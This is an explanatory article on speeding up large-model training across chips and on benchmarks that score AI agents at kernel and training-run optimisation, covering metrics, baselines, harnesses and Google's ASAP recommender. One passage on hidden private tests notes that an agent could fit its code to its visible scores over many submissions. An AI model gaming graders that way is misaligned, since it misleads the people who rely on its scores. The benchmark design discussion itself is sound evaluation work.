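# How Well AI Agents Do Machine-Learning Engineering and Systems Optimisation, and How It Is Measured

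## What does it take to make the training of a large model faster?

Systems optimisation for machine learning is the engineering that makes AI models train and run quickly on a given set of chips. Engineers find which part of a run slows down the rest, divide the model among the chips better, rewrite the small programs that the chips execute, and measure again. On 64 GPUs (the processors that do most AI training), a 10% inefficiency wastes about 154 GPU-hours a day, according to *Profiling Distributed Training*, a chapter of an online textbook, and large runs use thousands of GPUs. In the mid-2020s researchers began giving this work to AI agents, which are language models that run commands and edit code in a loop, and building benchmarks to measure how well the agents do it. Serving a finished model to users raises many of the same problems, but training raises nearly all of them, so it is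 the easier place to learn them.

### One training step

A language model consists of layers, each made up mostly of large matrices of numbers, the model's parameters. Training adjusts these parameters in small steps. Each step begins with a forward pass, in which the model runs a batch of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), through its layers to produce predictions. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every parameter, which measures how the error would change if that parameter changed. If several GPUs have each processed a different part of the batch, they exchange their gradients and average them. The optimiser then uses the gradients to update the parameters. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for each parameter, which adds substantially to memory use.

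At worst, the time of a training step is the sum of the times for the forward pass, backward pass, communication, optimiser and "other", which can include waiting for the next batch of data, for the CPU to issue work, or for the slowest GPU in the group. The total can be lower because a GPU can compute and send data at the same time. With 300 milliseconds of computation and 200 of communication, a step takes 500 milliseconds if the two run one after the other and 300 if they overlap perfectly. The gradient exchange is well suited to overlapping because the last layer's gradients are ready while the backward pass is still working on earlier layers. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an open book that draws on more than 4,000 training experiments on up to 512 GPUs, notes that overlapping slows the computation somewhat, because the communication programs usually run on the same processing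 units.

### Why a large model has to be split

Most training today uses mixed precision, in which most of the arithmetic runs on 16-bit numbers and the optimiser works on 32-bit ones. Each parameter then takes 2 bytes for its working value, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a 32-bit copy and 8 for the two averages kept by the Adam optimiser, 16 bytes in all. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1,120 GB. An Nvidia H100, the GPU in most of the examples below, has 80 GB, so the model needs at least 14 of them before it processes any tokens.

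In practice, training needs more than the minimum of fourteen GPUs. Some training libraries also keep a 32-bit copy of the gradients, which brings the total to 1,400 GB. The forward pass produces activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Their size grows in proportion to the batch size and, in a plain implementation of attention (the operation that lets each token draw on the others), with the square of the text's length. GPUs usually come in nodes, which are servers that hold eight GPUs connected by fast links. Two nodes have 1,280 GB of memory. Without the 32-bit copy of the gradients, that leaves about 10 GB per GPU for activations and everything else.

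Engineers therefore shard the model, dividing its parameters, data and computation among many chips. In principle, the chips together do the same computation as one enormous chip would. There are several ways to shard a model, which differ in what each chip stores and what it has to send to the others.

| Form of parallelism | What one GPU holds | What the GPUs send each other |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The whole model and a share of the batch | Gradients, once per step |
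| Data, fully sharded | A slice of all parameters, gradients and optimiser data, and a share of the batch | Each layer's parameters shortly before use, and gradients |
| Tensor | A slice of the matrices in every layer | Partial results, several times per layer |
| Sequence (or context) | A stretch of each text | What attention needs from the other stretches |
| Pipeline | Some of the layers | Activations, where one group of layers ends and the next begins |
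| Expert | Some of the "experts" in each layer that has them | Tokens, to their experts and back |

Plain data parallelism is the simplest method, but it saves no memory on the model itself. The gradients are the same size however little text each GPU handles, so spreading a fixed batch over more GPUs reduces the computation on each one but not the amount of data they exchange. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, part of the online book *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers at Google DeepMind, calculates that communication limits training speed once the number of tokens per chip falls below the chip's arithmetic rate divided by its network bandwidth. On a TPU v5p, one of Google's AI chips, that threshold is about 2,550 tokens per chip if the exchange uses one axis of the network, and 850 if it uses all three.

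Fully sharded data parallelism, also called ZeRO-3 or FSDP, removes the duplicate copies. With N GPUs, each stores 1/N of the 16 bytes per parameter and collects a layer's parameters just before it needs them. Hugging Face counts this as 50% more communication than plain data parallelism, whereas How To Scale Your Model treats the two as equal. Both are right, because the extra transfers happen in the forward pass, which otherwise has no communication and has enough computation to hide the time they take. As a rule of thumb, Hugging Face says this works up to about 512 GPUs.

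Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across GPUs. It saves memory on parameters and on much of the activations, but the GPUs have to combine their partial results before the layer can continue, so the communication is hard to overlap with computation. It works well within a node but badly across nodes, where Hugging Face puts the typical performance loss at around 43%. Sequence parallelism, in the narrow sense, supplements tensor parallelism by splitting the few operations it leaves whole, such as normalisation, along the text, without increasing the total amount of data sent. Context parallelism splits the text throughout the model. Most operations treat each token separately and are unaffected, but attention needs data from every earlier token, so the GPUs pass that data around in a ring while they compute on what they already have. This is worthwhile for very long texts, of 128,000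 tokens or more.

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers, called a stage. Little data has to move between GPUs, and in one of Hugging Face's tests, going from one node to two reduced performance by only 14%. However, GPUs sit idle for part of the time, because the second must wait for the first to finish, and the order reverses in the backward pass. Engineers split the batch into m micro-batches so that several stages can work at once. With p stages, the idle time (the "bubble") is then (p − 1)/m of the ideal running time, so eight stages and 32 micro-batches give 7/32, or about 22%. More micro-batches would shrink the bubble further, but the batch size limits their number. Giving each GPU v separate groups of layers divides the bubble by v but multiplies the communication by v.

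Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Placing the experts on different GPUs saves a lot of memory, but tokens must then be sent between GPUs and back in every such layer. To limit this traffic, the router in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, sends each token to experts on at most four nodes.

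Real runs combine these forms of parallelism. The number of parts along one dimension is its parallelism degree. For the forms that divide the GPUs among themselves, the degrees multiply, so a run with tensor degree 8, pipeline degree 4 and data degree 32 uses 1,024 GPUs. Tensor parallelism normally stays inside a node, while pipeline or fully sharded data parallelism spans the slower links between nodes. The full configuration of a job, called the training recipe, also includes the micro-batch size, memory settings, kernels and communication settings. After Hugging Face ruled out the impossible combinations, it still had thousands to run. Automatic planners such as Alpa searched this kind of space long before language-model agents did.

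### Paying for memory with time

Two more techniques make a model fit in memory, but both slow training. Recomputation discards most activations during the forward pass and computes them again, from a few saved ones, when the backward pass needs them. Full recomputation adds roughly 30% to the computation, because it amounts to a second forward pass and the forward pass is a third of the work. Engineers often recompute only the activations that take a lot of memory to store and little computation to produce.

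Offloading moves data that the GPU does not immediately need into the CPU's much larger memory, but the connection between them is slow. An H100 reads its own memory at about 3,350 GB/s, while its link to the CPU carries about 64 GB/s in each direction. If the 70-billion-parameter model is trained on 16 GPUs, offloading the 32-bit copy of the weights and Adam's averages moves 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter. Each GPU's share is about 52 GB, which takes about 0.8 seconds to bring in and another 0.8 seconds to send back. This delay is tolerable if a training step takes a minute, but it slows training severely if a step takes only a second.

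A fast recipe may still use one or both of these techniques. The memory they free may allow a larger micro-batch or a lower degree of tensor parallelism, and the speed gained can exceed the speed lost. Whether it does depends on the model and the cluster, and someone usually has to test it to find out.

### Throughput, MFU and the roofline

The simplest measure of training speed is throughput, usually given in tokens per second per GPU. It is useful for comparing two recipes for the same model on the same kind of chip, but it cannot show whether 10,000 tokens per second is good, because that depends on the model's size and the chip's speed.

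Model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU, corrects for both. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or a multiplication. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, define MFU as the arithmetic that the model mathematically requires, divided by what the chips could have done at their peak rate in the same time. The standard estimate of the requirement is 6 FLOPs per parameter per token: 2 in the forward pass (one multiplication, one addition) and 4 in the backward pass, which does two matrix products for each one on the way forward. So for a model of 8 billion parameters that trains at 10,000 tokens per second per GPU:

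8 × 10⁹ parameters × 6 FLOPs × 10,000 tokens/s = 4.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 480 TFLOP/s

The H100's peak for 16-bit arithmetic is 989 TFLOP/s, so the MFU is about 49%. Optimisation can't recover all of the other half, because H100s usually reach only 80 to 85% of their stated peak.

MFU does not count the operations used to recompute activations. If the same run recomputed all its activations, its chips would execute 8 FLOPs per parameter per token, and hardware FLOPs utilisation, a related measure that counts all executed operations, would be about 65%, but the model would learn no faster. MFU also describes only the steps that ran, so Sarkar and colleagues multiply it by "goodput", the share of clock time that a cluster spends training rather than saving its state, recovering from failures or waiting for data.

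MFU measures the efficiency of a whole run. The corresponding measure for a single operation is the roofline, an upper bound on speed set by how fast the chip computes and how fast it can fetch data from memory. *All About Rooflines* in How To Scale Your Model bases this bound on arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOPs an operation performs for each byte it moves. An H100 can perform 989 trillion FLOPs and move 3.35 trillion bytes in a second, a ratio of about 295 FLOPs per byte. Memory bandwidth limits operations whose arithmetic intensity is below that ratio, and compute speed limits those above it.

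Multiplying two 4096 by 4096 matrices, stored at 2 bytes per number, takes 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion, FLOPs. The chip has to read two matrices and write one, about 101 MB in total, so the intensity is about 1,365 FLOPs per byte. At the chip's peak rates, the arithmetic takes 139 microseconds and the memory traffic takes 30, so the arithmetic limits the speed. Adding the same matrices element by element moves the same 101 MB but takes only 17 million FLOPs, or one for every six bytes. The addition still takes 30 microseconds, more than a fifth of the time of the multiplication for 1/8,192 of the arithmetic. A chip with twice the arithmetic rate would not shorten it, because the memory traffic is the limit.

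Skipping the trip to memory saves time, and this is a large part of what kernels are for. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, or several fused together, on a GPU or TPU. If the kernel that multiplies the matrices also does any addition that comes next, while the results are still in the small, fast memory beside the processing units, the separate 30 microseconds mostly disappear. Engineers can leave fusion to a compiler, or write kernels themselves in the fairly high-level language Triton or in Nvidia's lower-level CUDA. Hugging Face ranks CUDA as the hardest and the fastest of these options, "if you get it right".

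The same reasoning applies between chips, with network bandwidth in place of memory bandwidth. The bottleneck is whichever of computation, memory bandwidth or communication limits the run.

### From profile to change

An engineer records a profile to find the bottleneck. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses profiles as its main evidence, and its profiles are typical. For every GPU, they list the operations the model executed, the kernels and communication events each operation launched, and the time of every event. A viewer draws these as parallel timelines. For TPUs, OpenXLA's *Trace Viewer Tool* may also show the FLOPs and bytes of a selected operation, though these come from the compiler and not from the run. Together with the measured duration, they are enough to compare the operation's performance with its roofline. Engineers skip the first step of a run because the software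 is still setting up its memory, which makes that step unrepresentative.

Some common patterns suggest why training is slow. Gaps between kernels suggest that the CPU cannot issue work fast enough. Computation and communication that alternate without overlapping suggest a scheduling problem. When an exchange between GPUs takes a long time, one GPU may be late and the others waiting for it. These patterns don't prove the cause, so the next step is to make a guess that a measurement can refute.

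Suppose a run on two nodes uses tensor parallelism of degree 16, and the profile shows an exchange after each group of matrix products that takes about as long as the products themselves and overlaps with nothing. The link between the nodes is probably the bottleneck. The engineer reduces the tensor degree to 8, so that those exchanges stay inside a node, and makes each node a pipeline stage. With 16 micro-batches, this should add a bubble of 1/16, about 6%, and save far more time than that. The engineer then profiles the run again. If the step is shorter by the expected amount, the result supports the diagnosis, and something else is now the bottleneck. If it is not, either the diagnosis was wrong or the change did some harm that the engineer had not foreseen.

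Developers often try to overlap more communication with computation, but this does not always make training faster. In their collection of profiles, Ding and colleagues found that higher overlap could go with longer steps, because the choices of parallelism that raise overlap can also raise the amount of data that has to be transferred. High MFU did generally go with short steps. They also found that the best configuration they could reach in one training framework ran up to three times slower than the best in another on identical hardware, a gap that an engineer could not close by tuning only the slower framework's settings.

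### Three levels of work, and what has to stay the same

*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 25 such tasks for AI agents, divides the work by scope into operators, modules and systems. An operator task covers one computation or data transfer, in practice usually a kernel. A module task covers one component of a pipeline that otherwise stays fixed, such as the part that compresses a model's stored attention data. A system task covers a complete training or serving workflow.

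A person or AI agent who is good at writing fast kernels is not necessarily good at speeding up a whole training run. If a kernel takes up 10% of a training step, making it twice as fast shortens the step by 5%, and even an infinitely fast kernel would save only 10%. Changes at the system level can bring larger gains, but changing one component can slow down another or expose a new bottleneck.

At every level, the engineer also has to know what must not change. FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, computes the same attention as the textbook formula, but in an order that needs far less memory traffic. Sharding also leaves the mathematics unchanged. Adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding slightly, so the results rarely match to the last digit, but the model learns the same thing. Other changes, such as a smaller or sparser architecture, raise throughput by altering what the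 model learns. Sarkar and colleagues argue that the architecture and the parallel layout should be chosen together, because two designs of equal predicted quality can differ several-fold in training throughput. That is sensible when planning a new model, but not when the task is to make an existing job faster.

Larger batches make communication easier to overlap with computation, so training processes more tokens per second. Beyond some batch size, though, the gradients are already almost free of noise and the model learns less from each extra token. Near the optimum, final quality is not very sensitive to the exact batch size, so a moderate increase may be harmless, but a large one reduces learning per token, which a measure of tokens per second doesn't show. Lower numerical precision may also make training faster but the model worse. A speedup therefore means little without a check on the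 result. Depending on the task, Hu and colleagues require an exact match, a match within a numerical tolerance, or a minimum quality of the model's output.

### The agent and its harness

An agent that takes on this work is a language model together with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, keeps it running and records what it does. The model receives the history of the run so far and issues an action, such as reading a file, editing code, starting the profiler or running a test. The harness executes the action and adds the result to the history, and the cycle repeats until the budget of time, GPU-hours or tokens runs out. Harnesses also affect how the agent behaves. In *Infrathon*, a hook prompts the agent to keep working when it tries to finish early. Claude Opus 5.5 ran in one harness (Claude Code) and the other five models ran in another (Codex CLI), so each *Infrathon*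 score reflects both the model and its harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) grew out of confusion over whether "harness" and "scaffold" mean the same thing. Anthropic treats them as synonyms and uses "evaluation harness" for the software that hands out the tasks and grades the outcome.

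## How is an agent's engineering work turned into a score?

An agent's score depends on the task as well as the agent. A benchmark's designers decide what code the agent starts from, which parts it may change, how long it has, which tests the result must pass and how to convert running time into a score. Reasonable designers make different choices, and these can change which of two agents scores higher.

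### The parts of a task

Hu and colleagues define every Infrathon task by five parts, τ = (W, P, E, R, T). Other benchmarks have much the same parts under other names.

- The workspace W is the starting code, or just an interface to fill in, with rules on what the agent may change.
- The public tests P are checks of correctness and speed that the agent can run while it works.
- The private tests E are hidden test cases, together with the scoring rule and limits on what the agent can learn from them.
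- The resources R are the hardware and software for the agent and for the grader.
- The time budget T includes the time the agent spends waiting for tools and grades.

One Infrathon task concerns the KV cache, the attention data that a language model stores about text it has already processed. The agent writes code that ranks the cache entries of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, so that the least important ones can be removed before the model receives a question about the text. The agent may not change the model. The public tests use 63 texts and 419 questions. The private tests use 1,812 other texts and 6,956 questions, including types of question that are not in the public tests. For 24 hours, the agent has one H100 GPU and the grader has seven, so a run uses 192 GPU-hours. The score is the quality of the model's answers with the reduced cache, as a percentage of their quality with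 the full cache, averaged over groups of tests and cache sizes.

When the agent submits a solution, another language model first checks it against the task's rules. If the solution fails, the agent gets the reason but no score. If it passes, the grader runs the private tests and returns a score, and the agent can revise its code and try again. The agent's final score is its best valid score within the budget. The agent never sees the private test cases, but it sees its scores on them, so it could fit its code to them over many submissions. Limits on the number and frequency of submissions restrict this.

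*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 722 kernels from machine learning, scientific computing and compiler tests. It uses two secret random seeds, one to generate the inputs for the scores the agent sees while it works and another to generate the inputs for the final grade. Its correctness check also allows for the rounding differences that come from reordering a sum. These typically grow with the square root of the number of terms, so the tolerance grows at the same rate.

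### Averaging speedups

The basic measure is speedup, the baseline's running time divided by that of the rewritten code. Suppose an agent correctly rewrites four kernels, with speedups of 0.5, 1.0, 1.2 and 20. The first kernel now runs half as fast as before, and the second runs at the same speed.

Arithmetic mean = (0.5 + 1.0 + 1.2 + 20) / 4 = 5.7

Geometric mean = (0.5 × 1.0 × 1.2 × 20)^(1/4) = 1.9

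One very large speedup can dominate the arithmetic mean. Here, the last kernel contributes 5.0 of the 5.7. In the geometric mean, a kernel that becomes twice as fast cancels one that becomes half as fast, which is why benchmarks usually use it for ratios. Neither mean shows how much time the agent saved overall. If each kernel originally took 100 microseconds, the four now take 200, 100, 83 and 5, so the total has fallen from 400 to 388, a speedup of only 1.03.

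Incorrect kernels complicate the average, so Budanaz and colleagues take the geometric mean speedup over solved tasks only and report the success rate beside it. Both numbers are needed because excluding a failed task can raise the mean. If the agent had got the first kernel wrong instead of making it slow, its mean speedup would have risen from 1.9 to 2.9, while its success rate would have fallen from 100% to 75%.

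Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, combined correctness and speed in one measure. In their 250 tasks, a model receives code written in PyTorch, the most common library for building AI models, and returns a faster version. They score a set of N tasks by

fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct result and a speedup greater than p) / N

With p = 0, fast_p is the share of correct results. The inequality is strict, so a speedup of exactly 1.0 does not count towards fast_1. The four kernels give a fast_1 of 50% and a fast_2 of 25%. The measure rewards success on many kernels, since one huge speedup cannot make up for failures elsewhere, but a kernel that is 1% faster counts as much towards fast_1 as one that is 20 times faster.

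### Measuring the distance to a target

A speedup has no upper limit, so it does not show how much improvement is still possible. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a set of 235 kernel tasks from Nvidia, therefore compare each kernel with a hardware limit, which they call the speed of light. It is the roofline expressed as a time: the kernel's FLOPs divided by the chip's arithmetic rate, or its bytes divided by the memory bandwidth, whichever is longer. With T_k for the agent's time, T_b for the baseline's and T_SOL for the limit, the score is

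S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that reaches the limit scores 1, a very slow one scores close to 0, and an incorrect one scores 0. If the limits for the four kernels are 50, 50, 75 and 4 microseconds, their scores are 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.99, with a mean of 0.62. The third kernel scores 0.75 with a speedup of only 1.2 because little further speedup was possible. If its limit had been 10 microseconds, the same speedup would have scored 0.55.

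Lin and colleagues also calculate the share of headroom reclaimed:

h = (T_ref − T_k) / (T_ref − T_SOL)

Here T_ref is the time of the original PyTorch code, which scores 0 on this scale. In their tests, speedup had almost no correlation (0.10) with how far a kernel remained from the limit. A kernel could be 10 times faster than the original code and still take more than 10 times as long as the limit, so speedup alone doesn't show how much room for improvement remains. The correlation with h was 0.98 for S and 0.81 for speedup. The 0.98 is weaker evidence than it seems, because when the original code is also the baseline, S equals 1/(2 − h), which nearly guarantees a high correlation. The limit is an estimate based on the shapes of the data, not the values, so an agent could legitimately beat it by exploiting a pattern in the values. Lin and colleagues treat any result that beats the limit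 as a reason to inspect both the limit and the kernel.

Where no physical limit is available, a known good solution can mark the top of the scale. RE-Bench (2024), a benchmark of research engineering tasks that human experts also attempted, puts the starting code at 0 and a reference solution at 1:

normalised score = (agent's result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

If the reference solution for the third kernel takes 80 microseconds, the agent's time of 83 microseconds scores 0.83. If the reference for the fourth takes 50 microseconds, the agent's time of 5 microseconds scores 1.9. A score of 1 means the agent matched the reference, and how impressive that is depends on how much work went into the reference.

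The share of a human record gap closed uses the same fraction, with the best human result in place of the reference. If people have cut a training run from 10 minutes to 8 and an agent gets it down to 9, the agent has closed 50% of the gap. It would also have closed 50% if the record were 9.8 minutes and the agent reached 9.9, so the size of the gap matters as well as the percentage. AIRS-Bench, a set of AI research tasks described in *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), has a similar scale that runs from the worst score of any tested agent to the best published result. Testing an agent worse than all the others would raise the score of every other agent still below the published best. AIRS-Bench also uses a logarithmic scale, on which an improvement from 90% to 99% accuracy counts as much as one from 99% to 99.9%.

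### Ranks and agreement with experts

Infrathon's 25 tasks have scores in units that no one can sensibly average, such as TFLOP/s, GB/s and video frames per second. For some training tasks the score is the number of percentage points of accuracy gained per hour of training, so a job that gains 4 points in one hour beats one that gains 6 points in two. Hu and colleagues combine these scores by ranking the K models on each task:

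rank score = 100 × average over tasks of (K − rank) / (K − 1)

A model that comes first on every task scores 100, and one that always comes last scores 0. The size of each win does not affect the score, and a model's score can change when another model enters the comparison.

Suppose a second agent, B, attempts the same four kernels as the first, A, and gets speedups of 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5.

| Rule | Agent A (0.5, 1.0, 1.2, 20) | Agent B (0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5) |
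|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| Geometric mean | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Speedup of the total time | 1.03 | 1.16 |
| fast_1 | 50% | 75% |
| fast_2 | 25% | 0% |
| Mean SOL-ExecBench score | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Rank score | 25 | 75 |

A does better under both means and fast_2, and B does better under the other rules, though their SOL-ExecBench scores are almost equal. In practice, an engineer would keep the old kernel wherever the new one is slower. The speedup in total time would then be 1.39 with A's work and 1.20 with B's, so A is the better agent for that engineer.

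A test of diagnosis or planning may not run any code. It can instead compare the agent's proposals, such as ways to split a model across chips, with an expert's choice:

top-k agreement = (cases where the expert's choice is among the agent's first k proposals) / (all cases)

Scoring an agent by whether its proposals include the expert's choice rewards it for agreeing with the expert. A different proposal counts as a miss even if it would have run faster. The score also needs to be compared with chance, because an agent that picks 3 of 10 possible answers at random will include the expert's choice 30% of the time.

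### Baselines, budgets, attempts and feedback

The same kernel can succeed against one baseline and fail against another. PyTorch normally runs operations one at a time ("eager" mode), but it also has a compiler that fuses some of them automatically. Which of the two is harder to beat depends on the task. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, the reasoning model OpenAI o1 had a fast_1 of 12% against eager mode and 4% against the compiler on complete model architectures. On single operations, DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model of the time, had a fast_1 of 12% against eager mode and 38% against the compiler, because the compiled code had a fixed overhead that slowed down small kernels. A strong baseline is therefore whichever version is fastest for the task.

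Later benchmarks set baselines that are harder to beat. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) treats automatic compilation as the minimum that a generated kernel must beat to be useful, and *FastKernels* (2026) compares against the kernels that ship in leading software for serving models. Lin and colleagues wrote their original code to be readable and portable, and they score against a separate baseline, which they may replace as better solutions appear. A score of 0.6 may therefore be harder to reach in a later release than in an earlier one.

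Large speedups can also come from the hardware. Budanaz and colleagues measured CPU and GPU code for the same 40 kernels against a CPU baseline. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B achieved a geometric mean speedup of 3.2 with its CPU code and 52.6 with its GPU code. Hand-tuned GPU code reached 36.5 against the same baseline, so the model's speedup over human work on the same chip would be roughly 1.4.

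Budgets can be in hours, GPU-hours or tokens. A limit in hours favours models that their providers serve quickly, while a token limit favours models that need few words. HPCAgent-Bench limits most runs to 50 million tokens and does not compare their duration, since one model, Kimi-K2.7, needed up to 32 hours to use what others used much faster. Even the number of tokens depends on a convention. An agent sends its whole history to the model at every turn, and providers charge less for the part they have already stored. Budanaz and colleagues define cost as

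C = w_in × new input tokens + w_cache × stored input tokens + w_out × output tokens

Their usual weights are 1, 0.1 and 1. Changing only the weights altered their cost comparisons by a factor of up to 2.4. The length of the time budget can also change which model leads. In Infrathon, the model that led after a quarter of the time was no longer ahead at the halfway point.

Most benchmarks that allow several attempts count the best one, which can raise a score a lot. On KernelBench tasks that combine several operations, DeepSeek-V3 had a fast_1 of 4% with one attempt and 37% with the best of 100. If every task had offered a 4% chance per attempt, 100 attempts would have solved about 98% of them. The real figure was far lower because the model had almost no chance on some tasks. On a group of 34 convolution tasks, it never produced a correct kernel. Budanaz and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B 20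 times on one text-search kernel. Its median speedup was 9.7 and its best was 99.5, so reporting only the best run would make the agent's speedup look ten times larger. Several short attempts don't always match one long one. With equal GPU-hours, the best of four short Infrathon runs matched a single long run on kernels but reached only 77% of its score on whole systems.

The same budget can also be used to give a model feedback between attempts. Ouyang and colleagues gave models ten turns to improve each kernel. On the tasks that combine operations, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 36% in a single attempt to 44% when it saw only its earlier code, 62% when it also saw errors and running times, and 72% when it also saw a profile. DeepSeek-V3 stayed between 5% and 7% whatever it saw, so a profile helps only if the model is good enough to use it.

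### Separating the model from its harness and skills

Budanaz and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the model, the harness and the instructions by changing one part at a time and running the same kernels before and after. They report three ratios, each of which is above 1 if the change helped:

success ratio = success rate after / success rate before

speed ratio = geometric mean speedup after / geometric mean speedup before, over kernels solved both times

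cost ratio = geometric mean cost before / geometric mean cost after, over all kernels

They then classify each effect as a difference, an equivalence (a change smaller than a factor of 1.2, or 10 percentage points for the success rate) or inconclusive. This is more informative than the usual test for a difference, because failing to find an effect is not evidence that there is none.

For each kind of change, the table combines results from three open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B, Kimi-K2.7 and OSS-120B. Claude Code was the standard harness. Asterisks mark differences that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

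| Change | Comparisons | Speed ratio | Success rate (points) | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add written advice on the programming language | 20 | 1.05 | −0.1 | 0.99 |
| Add profiling tools and advice | 7 | 0.96 | −1.1 | 1.21* |
| Ask for brief messages | 5 | 1.04 | +1.1 | 1.09 |
| Present the task as a code repository | 3 | 0.94 | +4.9 | 1.02 |
| Replace Claude Code with another harness | 4 | 1.14 | −8.8 | 0.98 |
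| Remove scores during the run (40 loop kernels) | 9 | 0.86* | −5.6* | 1.42* |

The language advice made no practical difference to speed, success or cost, and here the evidence is good enough to call the results equivalent. The profiling tools saved tokens without a measurable gain in speed. Seeing scores during the run mattered more, since agents without them wrote slower code and solved fewer kernels, though they also used fewer tokens. When agents could see their scores, allowing more than one submission did not make their code faster.

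Some differences between models don't show in the averages. Asking for brief messages made Qwen3.8-27B a third more expensive on one set of kernels and OSS-120B about a third cheaper. Supplying code that a program had already rewritten to expose its parallelism halved Qwen3.8-27B's token cost and made OSS-120B's results 1.23 times faster. Instructions that help one model may therefore not help another.

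The harness comparison is less conclusive. It compared Claude Code with mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, using two models and 20 kernels. Neither alternative was significantly faster, but with so few kernels and so much variation between runs, the tests could reliably detect only a speed difference of about 1.6 times or more. Qwen3.8-27B was 1.48 times faster in mini-SWE-agent, with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 2.39. The only clear effect was that OSS-120B cost 2.2 times as much in OpenHands. Of the 48 individual comparisons of all kinds, 6 showed a difference in speed, 5 showed equivalence and 37 were inconclusive.

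Changing the model had a larger effect in some settings. When both models wrote C for the CPU, Qwen3.8-27B's code was 1.26 times faster than OSS-120B's, about the same gain as from the best set of instructions. Its lead was 2.6 times as large when they wrote for the GPU. These results may not carry over to the strongest proprietary models, which Budanaz and colleagues did not test. They also don't show how much of Claude Opus 5.5's lead in Infrathon came from its harness, because the comparison did not include Codex CLI, the harness its rivals used. Hu and colleagues set every model's reasoning effort, which controls how much it thinks before it acts, to the maximum. That treats the models alike, but the ranking might differ at the cheaper settings many users would choose.

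## Can agents find why a training run is slow and propose a better way to split it across chips?

Google has built two systems that read a job's profile and recommend a new way to shard it across chips, and an engineer decides whether to try it. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, tested the earlier system on three training jobs that Google's engineers had already made faster. Each time, its top recommendation was the engineers' own solution. Ding, Han and colleagues (MLSys 2026), in *PROMPTS*, tested its successor on eight jobs, and the top recommendation matched the engineers' solution in seven.

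### How ASAP reaches its proposals

ASAP consists of three agents built on Google's Gemini Pro model. An engineer gives the Coordinator a run's identifier, and the Coordinator passes it to the Analyzer. The Analyzer fetches summary figures, such as the step time and the duty cycle (the share of the step during which the chips were busy). It also fetches each operation's time and efficiency, along with roofline data that indicate whether computation or memory limits that operation. It then reports the main bottleneck and the five operations that took the most time.

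The Proposal agent takes this report and searches a database of past optimisations, which records the configuration before and after each change and its effect. It looks up the relevant principles in a guide adapted from How To Scale Your Model and proposes three meshes. A mesh is a grid of the job's chips with one parallelism degree along each axis, so the degrees must multiply to the number of chips. Each proposal includes a reason, expected effects, trade-offs and citations.

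| Job | Degrees before (data, tensor, sequence) | Degrees after | Bottleneck according to ASAP | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 chips, TPU v5p | 8, 8, 8 | 16, 8, 4 | Computation | Compute time down 28% |
| 16 chips, TPU v6e | 4, 1, 4 | 4, 4, 1 | Memory bandwidth | Throughput up 1.43 times |
| 256 chips, TPU v5e | 4, 4, 16 | 8, 2, 16 | Communication | Throughput up 2.58 times, with a larger batch |

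ASAP does not run its proposals. The outcomes in the table come from the engineers' configurations, and ASAP gets credit for them because its top proposal was the same.

### The 16-chip job, step by step

The 16-chip job fine-tuned a small model and took 2.5 seconds per step. Its degrees were 4 × 1 × 4, which used all 16 chips. Because the tensor degree was 1, the job did not split its matrices, and according to the Analyzer, every chip held the whole model. The Analyzer concluded that the chips spent too much time moving data in and out of memory. ASAP recommended raising the tensor degree to 4 and lowering the sequence degree from 4 to 1, which would still use all 16 chips.

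This reduces memory traffic in the matrix products. Each chip now multiplies a quarter of the weights by a quarter of the tokens, instead of all the weights by a sixteenth of the tokens. The chip does the same amount of arithmetic but reads a quarter as many weights. This helps most when each chip has few tokens, because the weights then make up most of the traffic.

The gradient exchange shrinks too. In the usual ring method, each of N chips sends about 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the data they are averaging. If the whole model has P bytes of gradients, each chip sends:

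before, with all gradients on 16 chips: 2 × 15/16 × P = 1.875 P

after, with a quarter of the gradients on 4 chips: 2 × 3/4 × P/4 = 0.375 P

That is a fifth of the original amount, but groups of four chips now have to combine partial results in every layer. The engineers measured an overall gain of 1.43 times, so the change was worthwhile.

### Do the profiles support the diagnoses?

The gain was much larger than the operations in the Analyzer's list can explain. Removing a share f of a step's time gives a speedup of 1/(1 − f). Communication took 7.52% of the 16-chip job's step, so removing all of it would give a speedup of 1.08. Removing all five listed operations, which took 11.3% of the time, would give 1.13. A speedup of 1.43 means the step took 30% less time, so most of the gain must have come from operations the Analyzer did not list. Many small operations that wait for memory could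 account for it.

Even the "memory" label is doubtful for the largest operation, the gradient exchange. It used only 11% of the available memory bandwidth, while a memory-limited operation uses much closer to 100%. The links between the chips were probably the bottleneck. The new mesh reduces both memory traffic and traffic between chips, so it was a good recommendation either way.

For the 512-chip job, the five listed operations add up to only 2.63% of the step. The Analyzer called the job "highly optimized", although the engineers' next change cut its compute time by 28%. It based this on a duty cycle of 99.73%, but a chip can be busy almost all the time and still work inefficiently.

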